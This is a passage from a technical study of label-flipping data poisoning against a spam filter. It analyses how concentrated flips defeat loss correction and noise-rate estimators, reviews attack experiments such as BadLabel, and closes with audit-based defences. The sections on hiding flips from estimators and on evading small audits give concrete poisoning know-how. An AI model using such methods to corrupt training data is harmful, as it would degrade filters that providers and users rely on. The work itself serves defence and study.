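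Call the fraction in the formula $b$. The average corrected loss of a spam message is then $(1-b)\,\ell_+ + b\,\ell_-$, so $b$ is the weight that training puts on the wrong class. Without correction, $b$ is simply the local flip rate. The table compares the two for assumed rates of 30% and 10%:

| Local flip rate | Weight on the wrong class, no correction | Corrected, spam | Corrected, legitimate mail |
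|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | −0.50 | −0.17 |
| 10% | 0.10 | −0.33 | 0 |
| 30% | 0.30 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.17 | 1.50 |

The filter scores the wrong class higher once $b$ exceeds one half. This happens at a local flip rate of 60% for spam and 40% for legitimate mail, the same thresholds as in the attack on the cut-off.

Dividing by 0.6 amplifies any departure from the assumed rates. Each percentage point of flips above the assumed rate adds 1.67 points to $b$, or 10 points if the provider assumed a rate of 45% for both classes. Correction shrinks the bias only where the local flip rate is between about 19% and 75% for spam, or between about 6% and 25% for legitimate mail. The poisoned bank statements are far above the range for legitimate mail, so correction gives their wrong labels 1.5 times the weight they would have without it.

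A correct overall matrix makes these biases cancel only if the filter gives all messages of a class the same prediction. In the spam, the 1,500 delivery notices then contribute $1{,}500 \times 1.17 \approx 1{,}750$ and the other messages $3{,}500 \times (-0.5) = -1{,}750$. But a useful filter treats different kinds of mail differently. If the loss counts mistakes, the corrected estimate of the error rate is 0% for a perfect filter, which is right, but −30% for the poisoned filter, which repeats every label and has a true error rate of 20%. Minimising the corrected loss therefore selects the poisoned filter over the perfect one.

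An error rate cannot be negative, so a negative estimate on held-out messages is a warning to the provider that the assumed noise model is wrong. A careful poisoner can keep the estimate from going negative.

### Hiding flips from the estimators

Estimators that use only noisy labels find no noise in the poisoned collection if they can distinguish the four kinds of message. None of the 4,500 untouched legitimate messages is labelled spam, so the smallest ratio of spam labels to legitimate labels among the four kinds is zero. The smallest ratio of legitimate labels to spam labels is also zero, because all 3,500 untouched spam messages are labelled spam. One clean group in each class is enough for this result, however many labels are wrong elsewhere.

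Other estimators fail for related reasons:

| Estimator | Why concentrated flips mislead it | Estimated flip rates |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest ratio | One clean group per class sets the ratio | 0% and 0% |
| Anchor points | Their noisy posteriors are 0 and 1 | 0% and 0% |
| Volume minimisation | Only the full range from 0 to 1 encloses the posteriors | 0% and 0% |
| Neighbour agreement | Neighbouring labels always agree | 0% and 0% |
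| Lowest disagreement | A filter can match every label | 0% overall |
| Random recheck by staff | It counts errors wherever they are | 30% and 10% |

In the neighbour method, single, paired and triple spam labels all have a frequency of 0.4. The two equations then give label probabilities of 1 and 0, which correspond to noise-free labels.

The lowest-disagreement method comes from Angluin and Laird, and Diochnos describes it in detail. If some available filter is perfect on clean labels, its expected disagreement with randomly flipped labels equals the flip rate, so the lowest disagreement in a large sample estimates that rate. Angluin and Laird's search tries upper limits on the rate of 1/4, 3/8, 7/16 and so on until the lowest disagreement is clearly below the limit. The search stops at 3/8 with 20% of labels flipped at random, but at 1/4, the smallest limit it can return, with the concentrated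 flips.

Most of these methods depend on extreme values. The smallest ratio and the anchor points give the lowest flip rate in any group that clearly belongs to a class, whereas a random recheck gives the average over the class. These estimates agree only if the flip rate is the same throughout the class.

A poisoner can exploit this difference without producing an impossible posterior. Suppose accidental noise has already flipped 30% of spam labels and 10% of legitimate ones in the mailbox of lottery messages, invoices and replies, and the provider corrects for it perfectly. Of 400 lottery messages in one campaign, 280 are labelled spam. If the poisoner relabels 121 of those as legitimate, 159 spam labels remain, or 39.75% of the campaign, which is just below the cut-off, so the filter lets all 400 messages through.

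The estimators still return noise rates of 30% and 10%, because the highest and lowest posteriors come from other messages. Every posterior is between 0.1 and 0.7, so the class-conditional model fits perfectly. After correction, the campaign looks like an ambiguous kind of mail, 49.6% of which is spam.

Accidental noise reduces the number of labels a poisoner has to flip. Each flip here causes 3.3 mistakes, compared with about two on clean labels without correction. In general, the poisoner must flip an extra share of $(1-\rho_+-\rho_-)/2$ of the messages in a pure group, which is the distance from the corrected cut-off to either extreme of the noisy posterior. As the sum of the two rates approaches 1, the provider needs more data and the poisoner needs fewer flips.

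### Lowering the estimate with correct labels

A poisoner can also damage the filter by correcting labels. In the same mailbox, 46% of the 1,000 invoices are marked spam. The corrected filter blocks every invoice, and 400 of those blocks are mistakes.

Suppose the poisoner picks 200 messages from one lottery campaign and relabels as spam the 60 that are labelled legitimate. The highest noisy posterior rises from 0.7 to 1. An estimator that can single out this group returns $\rho_+ = 0$ and still returns $\rho_- = 0.1$. The cut-off moves to $(1 - 0 + 0.1)/2 = 0.55$, so the filter lets all the invoices through and its mistakes on them rise to 600.

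The poisoner has caused 200 extra mistakes by correcting 60 wrong labels. Staff who recheck those labels will find nothing wrong.

The number of changes the attack needs depends on how small a group the estimator accepts. The anchor-point method may rely on a single message, and the ranking method of de Juan and colleagues accepts groups as small as 50. Best Bin Estimation penalises small groups, so with the provider's sample sizes the poisoner would have to clean about 600 lottery messages. That takes 180 changes, still fewer than the 200 mistakes they cause.

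### Raising the estimate is expensive

Inflating the estimate is harder, because the poisoner has to contaminate every pure group of a class. If the poisoner leaves one untouched, the estimator can use it instead.

Suppose a mailbox has the same three kinds of message and all labels are right. Every lottery message is spam, every reply is legitimate, and 46% of the invoices are spam. The best filter lets the invoices through and makes 460 mistakes. To make the provider overcorrect and block them, a poisoner must push the cut-off below 0.46, so the estimate of $\rho_+$ must exceed that of $\rho_-$ by more than eight percentage points. This takes about 355 label flips spread evenly over all 4,400 lottery messages. The filter then blocks the invoices and makes 540 mistakes.

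A poisoner can instead attack the invoices directly by relabelling 41 legitimate ones as spam. This raises the share marked spam from 46% to 50.1%, and even an uncorrected filter then blocks invoices. Inflating the estimate takes almost nine times as many flips to cause the same 80 extra mistakes.

A poisoner can inflate the estimated noise rate with few flips only when a class has a single small pure group. If 200 lottery messages were the only mail that was certainly spam, and no other kind of mail were more than 90% spam, flipping the labels on 20 of the lottery messages would raise the estimated $\rho_+$ from 0 to 10%.

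### Two mailboxes with the same data

Some attacks defeat every learner, whatever loss function it uses. Kearns and Li prove this in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* by constructing two situations that produce identical training data. Their construction draws positive and negative examples from separate sources, and Diochnos gives a simpler one with a single source.

Suppose 90% of the mail is replies, which are legitimate, and 10% is delivery notices, which are spam in mailbox A and genuine in mailbox B. For each training example, an adversary has probability $\eta$ of being able to replace both the message and its label. The adversary uses every such opportunity to insert a delivery notice with the wrong label.

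Correctly labelled delivery notices then make up a share $0.1\,(1-\eta)$ of the data, and wrongly labelled ones a share $\eta$. The two shares are equal when $\eta = 0.1/1.1$, or about 9.1%. Both mailboxes then produce the same data: 82% replies, 9% delivery notices marked spam and 9% marked legitimate. However much data a learner has, it must treat the delivery notices the same way in both mailboxes, so it gets all of them wrong in one.

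If the share of delivery notices is $\varepsilon$, the threshold is

$$\eta = \frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}.$$

At or above this rate, no learner can guarantee an error below $\varepsilon$. An adversary with more turns than it needs can supply honest examples on the extra ones.

The adversary in this argument can edit inputs as well as labels, so it can use every turn on delivery notices. If its turns fell at random and it could only flip labels, it could attack only a share $\eta$ of the delivery notices, and most of their labels would stay correct whenever $\eta$ is below one half. Kearns and Li stress that such added powers crucially affect how much error a learner can tolerate.

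A poisoner who chooses which labels to flip can make the two mailboxes identical without editing any messages. Flipping half the labels on the delivery notices, or 5% of all labels, is enough. For this purpose, choosing which labels to flip helps the poisoner more than rewriting messages on random turns.

A randomised filter can halve the error a poisoner causes. If the filter tosses a coin for each delivery notice, it gets half of them wrong in either mailbox, so its error is 5% instead of a possible 10%. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) constructs learners that achieve this improvement in general, with an error of $\tfrac12\,\eta/(1-\eta)$ against an adversary who replaces examples on random turns. For nasty noise, in which the adversary sees the sample and picks the examples to replace, the best deterministic error is $2\eta$. Randomised learners can reach $1.5\,\eta$,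 or $\eta$ if the distribution of inputs is fixed in advance.

The damage also has a limit. Suppose some available filter is perfect and the provider picks the filter that disagrees least with the labels. If a poisoner has changed a share $\eta$ of the labels, the perfect filter disagrees with that share, so the chosen filter disagrees with no more. The chosen filter is therefore wrong on at most $2\eta$ of the same messages when measured against their clean labels. With 2,000 flips this limit is 40%, which the attack with 3,998 mistakes almost reaches. In Kearns and Li's corresponding result, minimising disagreements reaches an error below $\varepsilon$ if the error rate in the data is below $\varepsilon/4$ and the sample is large enough.

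Loss correction with unequal rates weakens this limit. If the provider keeps the matrix with rates of 30% and 10% and the poisoner uses all 2,000 flips on legitimate mail, the 40% threshold lets the poisoner block up to 4,999 legitimate messages, compared with at most 3,999 for the uncorrected filter.

### Flips that stay below one half at every input

An adversary does much less damage if every message is still more likely to be labelled correctly than not. In Massart noise, each label flips with a probability $\eta(x)$ that may depend on the input but never exceeds some bound $\eta_b$ below one half. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025) interprets Massart noise as the work of an adversary who sets the flip probabilities. Bots could produce this kind of noise if they reached only some of the copies of each message.

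Noise-ignorant training keeps its guarantee here if a message's content determines its class, because the most likely label for every message is still the right one. The provider needs only enough data and a filter that does not memorise the training data. Sloan's theorem gives a similar guarantee against an adversary who can act only on randomly chosen examples.

Loss correction can lose this guarantee. Suppose the poisoner flips 45% of the labels on 1,000 bank statements, 50 labels elsewhere in the legitimate mail, and a random 30% of the spam labels. The poisoner has again flipped 1,500 spam labels and 500 legitimate ones, and no kind of message has a flip rate above one half. A filter that ignores the noise makes no mistakes. A filter corrected with the true overall matrix uses a cut-off of 0.4, so it blocks all 1,000 bank statements, whose noisy posterior is 0.45. Correction is safe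 against every flip rate below one half only if the two assumed rates are equal, because otherwise the cut-off moves away from 0.5.

Where the classes overlap, a poisoner can also defeat training that ignores label noise. The invoices are 60% spam. If the poisoner flips 20% of the spam labels and none of the others, only 48% of the invoices are marked spam, so a filter that ignores the noise lets them through.

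The guarantees are weaker for restricted filters. Diochnos describes an efficient algorithm by Diakonikolas and colleagues for learning linear classifiers under Massart noise. It guarantees an error of at most $\eta_b$ plus a small margin, measured against the noisy labels. If $\eta_b$ is 45%, the algorithm may disagree with 45% of the labels even when only 5% of them are wrong, so the guarantee does little to limit the clean error.

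Rare kinds of message remain exposed even below one half. Liu gives a lower limit on the probability that correction beats memorisation for an input that appears $l$ times and has flip rate $e$, assuming that the correction uses the right local rates:

$$1 - e^{-2l\left(\frac12 - e\right)^2},$$

where the first $e$ is the base of the natural logarithm. For this limit to reach 95%, the input must appear 38 times at a flip rate of 30%, 150 times at 40%, and 600 times at 45%. A poisoner who stays below one half can therefore still do harm by targeting campaigns with few copies.

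The bound limits the probability that a label is flipped, but a poisoner who picks individual labels can exceed it. If a message appears only once and the poisoner is certain to flip its label, its flip rate is 1, even if the poisoner changes only 1% of the collection. The provider can then rely on the bound only for groups of similar messages, and only if the poisoner has flipped fewer than half the labels in every group the filter can tell apart.

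## Experiments in which chosen flips defeat noise-robust training

The calculation of damage from chosen flips in the previous section was for a simplified filter. Researchers have also used chosen flips to attack real training methods, including several designed to withstand wrong labels.

### Early attacks on support vector machines

The earliest label-flipping attacks targeted spam filters. In 2010, Barreno and colleagues labelled legitimate messages as spam. In 2011, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov flipped labels to attack support vector machines, which place the boundary between two classes as far as possible from the nearest examples. Xiao, Xiao and Eckert did the same in 2012. *Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination* (Xiao, Biggio and colleagues, 2022, but dating from about 2014) improved the 2011 and 2012 attacks and added two new ones.

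The attacker in these experiments knows the training data, the clean labels and the learning method, and may flip a fixed number of labels. Finding the most harmful set of flips is computationally intractable, so the attacker searches for a very harmful one, for instance by building up groups of flips that do more harm together than separately.

With 20% of the labels flipped, the same share as in the provider's collection, the attacks raised the error rate on real datasets to almost 50%, close to random guessing. With the same number of random flips, the error rate barely reached 30%. In an artificial example with two features, flipping 20 chosen labels out of 200 raised the error rate from 2.5% to 21.75%.

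An error of almost 50% exceeds the 40% limit that the previous section gave for when 20% of the labels are flipped. That limit holds only if some classifier is perfect and the learner minimises the number of disagreements with the labels. A support vector machine instead minimises the hinge loss, which grows with the distance between a mislabelled example and the boundary, so a few flips far from the boundary can move it a long way.

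Flipping the labels farthest from the boundary worked well against machines with a straight boundary but poorly against those with a curved one, probably because a curved boundary can bend around isolated wrong labels. The four more elaborate attacks worked against both. Xiao and colleagues warn that a curved boundary may even be easier to distort than a straight one.

These experiments tested ordinary support vector machines, trained on at most 500 examples, and no methods designed for noisy labels. *Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks* (2025) later trained support vector machines to resist an opponent who flips labels.

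### BadLabel against eleven methods

In *BadLabel*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2024) attacked deep networks and methods built for label noise. They trained an ordinary network on clean labels, tracked which wrong labels fit each image worst, and gave those labels to a chosen share of the images. They then trained eleven noise-robust methods on the resulting dataset, also called BadLabel.

The table gives percent accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 test images after training with 40% of the labels wrong. SOP, the only method in the table not described earlier, gives each training example extra parameters that can absorb a wrong label.

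| Method | Symmetric noise | Instance-dependent noise | BadLabel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise-ignorant training | 79.9 | 78.9 | 58.8 |
| T-revision | 86.8 | 78.5 | 57.2 |
| Peer loss | 87.1 | 81.1 | 55.8 |
| Co-Teaching | 84.8 | 73.4 | 56.8 |
| DivideMix | 95.1 | 85.8 | 58.4 |
| ProMix | 97.0 | 91.3 | 48.4 |
| SOP | 95.6 | 83.3 | 66.3 |

All six special methods in the table beat noise-ignorant training under symmetric noise. Under BadLabel, seven of the eleven methods did worse than noise-ignorant training. ProMix, the best method under symmetric noise, lost half its accuracy. These figures come from the epoch with the highest test accuracy, and the averages over the last ten epochs are lower.

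The damage depends heavily on the proportion of labels flipped. With 20% of the labels wrong, ProMix still reached 95.0% accuracy under BadLabel, compared with 97.4% under symmetric noise. With 80% wrong, DivideMix's accuracy fell from 82.0% under symmetric noise to 6.9% under BadLabel, below the 10% expected from random guessing among ten classes.

The pattern was similar on the other two datasets. With 40% of CIFAR-100 labels wrong, DivideMix reached 42.7% accuracy under BadLabel and 75.0% under symmetric noise, T-revision reached 40.6% and 60.4%, and peer loss reached 37.1% and 51.1%. On MNIST, BadLabel sometimes did less damage than other noise. With 80% of the labels wrong, T-revision reached 21.8% under BadLabel and 11.5% under the benchmark's instance-dependent noise.

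A poisoner does not need to know the exact network the provider will train. Zhang and colleagues chose the flips with an 18-layer network and then ran the noise-robust methods on a 40-layer network of a different design. With 40% of CIFAR-10 labels wrong, DivideMix and peer loss both reached 57.1% accuracy, and T-revision reached 33.3%.

### Why these methods fail

Under BadLabel, the accuracy of noise-ignorant training follows the share of correct labels closely:

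| Wrong labels in CIFAR-10 | Correct labels | Accuracy, BadLabel | Accuracy, symmetric noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 76.8% | 85.2% |
| 40% | 60% | 58.8% | 79.9% |
| 60% | 40% | 39.6% | 69.8% |
| 80% | 20% | 17.8% | 43.0% |

The network therefore misclassifies new images about as often as the training labels are wrong. Unlike random flips, the chosen flips follow a pattern, which the network learns and applies to new images.

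Zhang and colleagues attribute this to which images are mislabelled. Ordinary instance-dependent noise mostly affects images near a class boundary, where the true class is hard to tell. BadLabel tends to mislabel images far from any boundary, and these wrong labels form clusters. Within a cluster, there may be too few correct labels to outweigh the wrong ones, as with the fake delivery notices in the previous section.

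Networks also learn clusters of typical images easily, so they fit the wrong labels on these clusters before they fit right labels, the reverse of the usual order. Under BadLabel, wrong labels had lower losses than right ones after five epochs, and after ten the losses were nearly indistinguishable. Co-Teaching and DivideMix treat labels with a high loss as suspect, so they keep many of the wrong ones. Islam and colleagues saw both methods fail for a similar reason on label errors that nobody had deliberately chosen.

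The other two families of methods have their own weaknesses. T-revision starts from the most confidently classified images, many of which probably have wrong labels under BadLabel. Peer loss rewards agreement with the labels beyond chance, and a network that has learned the clusters achieves this.

Clustered label errors do harm even when no adversary chooses them. *Robust Testing for Deep Learning using Human Label Noise* (2024) compared clustered errors, meant to resemble human mistakes, with errors near the class boundaries. On CIFAR-10, clustering lowered the accuracy of the tested methods by 4.5 to 9.0 points when 35% of the labels were wrong, and by 13.9 to 30.1 points when 70% were. Part of the damage from BadLabel may therefore come from clustering rather than from the precise choice of flips.

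### Robust DivideMix and where it fails

Zhang and colleagues also propose a repair. They noticed that after a few epochs, the wrong labels in BadLabel have low losses but are easy to disturb. A small change to all the labels, in the direction that increases the loss, raises the loss of the wrong labels above that of the correct ones. Their method, Robust DivideMix, uses this as follows:

1. Train two networks on the noisy labels for a few epochs.
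2. Disturb the labels and calculate the losses again.
3. Keep the labels whose losses stay low, and treat all other images as unlabelled.
4. Continue training, with each network choosing the labelled images for the other. Update the choice only when the losses separate clearly into two groups.

With 40% of CIFAR-10 labels wrong, this raised accuracy under BadLabel from 58.4% to 86.7%. The table compares it with ordinary DivideMix, again in percent:

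| Data and noise | DivideMix | Robust DivideMix |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 40% BadLabel | 58.4 | 86.7 |
| CIFAR-10, 60% BadLabel | 28.4 | 76.5 |
| CIFAR-10, 80% BadLabel | 6.9 | 27.4 |
| CIFAR-100, 40% BadLabel | 42.7 | 46.6 |
| CIFAR-10, 80% symmetric | 82.0 | 61.6 |
| CIFAR-10, 40% flips to a similar class | 94.2 | 86.9 |
| CIFAR-10, human errors (worst set) | 92.6 | 92.7 |
| Clothing1M, real errors | 74.8 | 74.1 |

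The repair helps most on CIFAR-10 with 40% or 60% of the labels wrong. On CIFAR-100 the gain at 40% is small, and RoG did better there with 58.6%. RoG is an older method that fits a simple statistical model to a trained network's features. Robust DivideMix also loses 7 to 20 points on two kinds of ordinary noise.

The best size for the disturbance also depends on the noise. Zhang and colleagues used 0.2 for ordinary noise on CIFAR-10, 0.8 for 40% BadLabel and 1.0 for 60%. Using 0.2 under 40% BadLabel lowered accuracy from 86.7% to 70.3%. Using 0.8 lowered average accuracy under symmetric noise from 86.5% to 74.5%, and under 60% BadLabel it gave 50.5% instead of 76.5%. A provider who does not know whether someone has poisoned the labels, or how many were flipped, cannot tell which value to use.

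Step 4 matters as much as the disturbance. When Zhang and colleagues let the networks update their choice at every epoch, accuracy under 40% BadLabel fell to 53.5%, lower than with noise-ignorant training.

Robust DivideMix relies on the assumption that easily disturbed labels are wrong. Under the signal-strength bounds, some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. A poisoner who knows the assumption could look for flips that are hard to disturb. Zhang and colleagues chose their flips to defeat ordinary training, so their results do not measure how well Robust DivideMix would withstand such a poisoner.

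### Honest and malicious labellers

In BadLabel, a single attacker can change any label in the dataset. In practice, many people supply labels and only some of them may be malicious. Dawson and Polikar (2021), in *Rethinking Noisy Label Models*, simulated this with neural networks as the labellers. Each network learned from its own small training set and then labelled other images, with one label per image.

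Honest labellers gave their best guess, which was wrong for about 7.6% of the images in MNIST and 9% in SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. Malicious labellers gave their second-best guess, which they believed was the most plausible wrong answer. They did not know the clean labels, so they sometimes gave the right answer by mistake.

In the first attack, one malicious labeller supplies a large share of the dataset's labels. For MNIST, nine honest labellers supplied 1,000 labels each, while the malicious one supplied up to 49,000, or about 84% of the total. DivideMix and two other noise-robust methods, SEAL and PLC, failed as the number of malicious labels grew. Once malicious labels outnumber honest ones, the most common label for almost every kind of image is wrong, and these methods use no other information to correct it.

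Dawson and Polikar's own method also uses the record of who labelled what. It has three stages:

1. For each labeller, train a model that predicts how that labeller would label any image.
2. Let all the models label every image, and combine their answers with an algorithm that weighs the reliability of the sources.
3. Train the final classifier on the combined labels with DivideMix.

This method stayed accurate under the heaviest flooding because the 49,000 malicious labels accounted for only one of the ten answers for each image. The first two stages removed most of the malicious labels but left honest mistakes, which DivideMix then handled.

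In the second attack, each of the ten MNIST labellers supplied 5,800 labels, and the number of malicious labellers ranged from zero to nine. The method tolerated a larger share of malicious labellers than its rivals did, but it failed when there were so many that their answers outweighed the honest ones.

For an email provider, the same approach would stop one hijacked account from casting thousands of harmful votes. It would do less against attackers with many accounts, such as the bots that Ramachandran and colleagues studied.

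Dawson and Polikar did not tune any of the methods, and they report trends instead of benchmark scores. Their malicious labellers lied about every image they received. The experiments do not cover a subtler labeller who answers honestly most of the time and lies about only one kind of image.

### Sabotaged labels in a spam filter

The experiment closest to the provider's situation comes from an online gaming company that filters spam from players' chat. Chuang, Huang and Li (2025) report in *DINA* that some of the company's annotators feared losing their jobs to AI and deliberately mislabelled messages. The training set has 394,681 messages in Chinese, about 8% of them marked spam. Two trusted experts labelled a separate test set of 1,000 messages.

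A pretrained language model fine-tuned on the noisy labels reached 83.5% test accuracy. Chuang and colleagues adapted Dawson and Polikar's three stages and added a fourth, which trains the model on messages with some characters altered, as spammers often do. The full method reached 90.3%.

The gain is encouraging, but it is unclear how much comes from handling sabotaged labels. The fourth stage may have contributed, and Chuang and colleagues do not report how many labels were wrong or how many of the errors were deliberate. They also tested the earlier stages on simulated flips at rates from 10% to 90%. Those stages beat DivideMix, SEAL and PLC at most rates, but the labels used to measure accuracy were also noisy.

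### Flips that approach the harm of gradient attacks

In federated learning, many participants train one shared model. Each computes a gradient, the direction in which the model should change to fit that participant's data, and a server combines the gradients into one update. A malicious participant who can send any gradient has great power over the model. *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels* (El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi, 2025) examines how much of that power remains if the attacker can only flip labels.

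Their attacker sees the current model and gradients in every round and flips the labels that push the update furthest from the honest direction. They prove that this choice is the best possible for a single round when the model is a linear classifier and the server averages the gradients. The proof does not cover the harm over a whole training run.

On MNIST and CIFAR-10, these flips generally did more damage than the same number of random flips, and accuracy dropped measurably even when the attacker changed only a small share of the labels. The attack also worked on a small neural network, and against servers that use the median instead of the average or discard the highest and lowest 10% of values. Against these servers, it did almost as much damage as Little-is-Enough, an attack in which malicious participants send false gradients that lie a few standard deviations from the honest average.

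Access to many labels helped the attacker more than permission to flip a large share of them. An attacker who can flip 5% of the labels, chosen from half the data, has more harmful flips to choose from than one who must flip every label in a fixed 5%. For the provider, this suggests that many hijacked accounts casting a few false votes each may be more dangerous than a few accounts that cast only false votes.

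The flips are also hard to spot from gradient size, because the attacker's gradients were on average within 3% of the size of the honest ones. However, the attacker chooses new flips in every round, whereas someone poisoning a stored mail collection has to choose once. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi tested defences that change how the server combines gradients, but not loss correction.

### Pretrained features and newer losses

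Pretrained features protect well against ordinary label noise. Feng and colleagues' frozen network held up under 90% symmetric noise, and a linear classifier on DINOv2 features did well on human labelling errors. *Intrinsic Gradient Suppression for Label-Noise Prompt Tuning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) also tests CLIP, a model pretrained on images and their captions, with no further training, so wrong labels cannot affect it. CLIP was moderately accurate on all the datasets, but noise-robust methods that learned from the noisy labels did better.

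None of these three experiments used chosen flips. Results on support vector machines are a reason for caution, because chosen flips did about as much damage to machines with a straight boundary as to those with a curved one. A linear classifier on frozen features also has a straight boundary. It cannot memorise scattered flips, but a large cluster of wrong labels could still shift its boundary.

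The same gap exists for new training losses. *Learning to Forget with Information Divergence Reweighted Objectives for Noisy Labels* (Birrell and Ebrahimi, 2025) presents a loss that reduces the influence of examples the network fits badly. The paper recommends the loss for cases where an adversary can alter the labels, but its experiments cover only symmetric, asymmetric, human and other real-world noise. On CIFAR-10, the loss reached 87.7% accuracy with 40% symmetric noise and 84.6% with 40% flips to similar classes.

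Their main theorem also assumes that every input has the same flip rate and that the correct label is always the most likely one. Chosen flips can violate both assumptions. Since the wrong labels in BadLabel have low losses early in training, the method might keep those labels and reduce the influence of correct ones instead.

### Knowledge, budgets and the transition matrix

Most of these attackers had advantages that a real poisoner may lack. The attackers in the support vector machine experiments and in BadLabel knew every clean label, and El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi's attacker also saw the model during training. Knowing the clean labels is less of an obstacle for spammers, who know which messages they sent, but controlling other people's labels is harder.

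The experiments also often flipped a large share of the labels. In the provider's collection, 40% BadLabel would mean 4,000 wrong labels. But a poisoner with a narrow goal needs far fewer. In the previous section, 121 flips were enough to let a campaign of 400 messages through. Letting those messages through would lower overall accuracy by only four points, so a single accuracy figure could easily hide the attack.

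None of these experiments measures how far chosen flips distort the estimate of $T$. T-revision is the only one of the eleven methods tested on BadLabel that estimates a transition matrix, and Zhang and colleagues report its accuracy but not the error in its matrix. Its 57.2% accuracy could therefore come from a poorly estimated matrix, a network that learned the flips, or both. Training with the true matrix, as Feng and colleagues did for random flips, would separate the two causes.

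A simpler experiment would test the estimators directly. Researchers could take a collection of mail with known clean labels and flip the labels on 30% of the spam and 10% of the legitimate mail, once at random and once by whole campaigns. If the calculations in the previous section hold for real data, the estimators would return about 30% and 10% in the first case and close to zero in the second.

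## Auditing the labels and choosing a defence

Loss correction helps when errors fall at random within each class, and it can do harm when a poisoner has chosen them. A provider can often tell the two cases apart by having staff recheck some of the labels, in three steps:

1. Recheck a random sample and estimate the flip rates.
2. Compare error rates across kinds of message, sources and labellers.
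3. Compare the audited flip rates with the rates that an estimator finds in the noisy labels alone.

### Rechecking a random sample

Staff draw 200 of the 10,000 messages at random and decide the true class of each without seeing its label. Suppose they find 100 spam messages, 30 of them marked legitimate, and 100 legitimate messages, 10 of them marked spam. The estimated flip rates are 30% for spam (95% confidence interval 22% to 40%) and 10% for legitimate messages (5.5% to 17%).

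The provider can narrow these intervals without rechecking more messages, because it knows that 4,000 messages are marked spam and 6,000 legitimate. In the sample, 30 of the 120 messages marked legitimate are spam, which scales to 1,500 of the 6,000. Of the 80 marked spam, 70 are spam, which scales to 3,500 of the 4,000. The estimated share of spam marked legitimate is again 1,500/5,000, or 30%, but its standard error falls from 4.6 percentage points to 3.4. Without using the known totals, the provider would need to recheck about 350 messages to get the same standard error.

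Simple counting gives a corrected cut-off of 0.40, with an interval of 0.35 to 0.45. The invoices, 46% of which are marked spam, lie just above this interval, so 200 checks are barely enough to justify blocking them. Estimating the 30% rate to within five points takes about 320 rechecked spam messages. Finding that many means checking about 650 random messages if half the mail is spam, or 3,200 if a tenth is.

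Staff make mistakes too, and if they misjudge 5% of messages, a collection with perfect labels will appear to have flip rates of about 5%. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, asked three crowd workers to label each CIFAR-10 training image. Individual workers were wrong on 17% to 18% of images, and a majority vote of the three was wrong on 9%, so it is worth having more than one person judge the difficult messages.

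If the provider only needs to know whether the two flip rates differ, it can use the test in *Hypothesis Testing for Class-Conditional Label Noise* (Poyiadzi, Twomey and colleagues, 2021), which requires no rechecking. Experts pick out messages that are equally likely to be spam or legitimate. The noisy posterior of such a message equals the corrected cut-off, which is 0.5 if the rates are equal and 0.4 in the example. The provider fits a logistic regression to the noisy labels and checks whether its prediction for these messages is further from 0.5 than chance would explain. *Hypothesis Testing for Class-Conditional Noise Using Local Maximum Likelihood* (Yang, Poyiadzi and colleagues, 2023) extends the test to more flexible models.

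The test assumes that flip rates are the same throughout a class. If a poisoner mislabels only the delivery notices and bank statements, the ambiguous messages keep their correct labels, and the test finds no difference between flip rates of 30% and 10%.

### Comparing kinds of message, sources and labellers

In the attack on the delivery notices and bank statements, the audit of 200 messages will include about 30 of the 1,500 notices and 10 of the 500 statements, all mislabelled, and about 160 other messages, all labelled correctly. If errors fell at random within the spam, only about 9 of the 30 notices would be mislabelled. The probability that all 30 errors among 100 spam messages fall on the notices by chance is less than one in $10^{25}$.

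Smaller attacks need a second check. In the attack that hides 400 lottery messages with 121 flips on top of accidental noise, about 60% of the campaign's labels are wrong, compared with 30% for other spam. The audit contains about 8 of these messages, about 5 mislabelled. At a 30% error rate, 5 or more errors would occur by chance about 6% of the time, which is weak evidence when staff are comparing dozens of campaigns. If they recheck 40 more messages from the campaign, they should find about 24 errors instead of 12. At a 30% error rate, that many would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 times.

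The provider should make the same comparison between accounts. If 15 hijacked accounts cast 100 false votes each, the audit contains about two votes from each, both wrong. An honest but careless account with a 20% error rate would also get both wrong 4% of the time, so staff should check ten more votes before discarding an account's labels. Both comparisons are necessary, because only the comparison by kind of message can reveal an attack in which 1,500 accounts cast one false vote each, and only the comparison by account can reveal a single account that mislabels a little of everything.

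Errors may also be uneven without any attack. Wei and colleagues found that the pattern of mistakes in their crowd labels changed with the features of the image.

### Comparing the audit with an estimate from noisy labels

With concentrated flips, the audit gives flip rates of about 30% and 10%, while the estimators that use only noisy labels return 0% for both. The confidence interval for the first rate lies entirely above 20%, so sampling error cannot explain the gap. But the better estimators in the comparison by Yao and colleagues were wrong by 0.12 to 0.16 on average, so a gap of ten points is weak evidence.

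If the audited rates are higher than the estimated ones, some kinds of message have far more errors than others, either because a poisoner chose them or because people find them confusing. If the audited rates are lower, the estimator has probably counted real ambiguity as noise, as it does in the mailbox where every label is right. The audit finds no errors there, so the provider should leave the loss uncorrected.

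This comparison can also expose the attack that uses only correct labels, which lowers the estimate of $\rho_+$ from 30% to 0%. The audited rate is still about 29%, so using it instead of the estimate defeats the attack.

The comparison does not reveal the attack with 121 flips, which raises the true rate from 30% to 32.4% but leaves the estimate at 30%. Detecting a difference that small would require rechecking more than 2,000 messages.

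### When only a few labels are wrong

Suppose a poisoner flips 50 of 10,000 otherwise correct labels. A random audit of 200 messages has about a $0.995^{200}$, or 37%, chance of missing them all. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 600 checks. If staff find no errors in 200 checks, they can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 150 labels are wrong, and 150 flips are enough to hide a campaign of 299 messages.

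A stratified audit makes better use of the same effort. Suppose clustering software sorts the collection into 40 groups of similar messages, and one group is a campaign of 99 messages, 50 of them mislabelled. If staff check five messages from every group, they have a 3% chance of missing all the wrong labels in that campaign. The audit works because a poisoner has to flip about half of a group's labels to change what an uncorrected filter learns. If the software instead puts the campaign in a group of 1,000 messages, five checks have a 23% chance of finding a wrong label.

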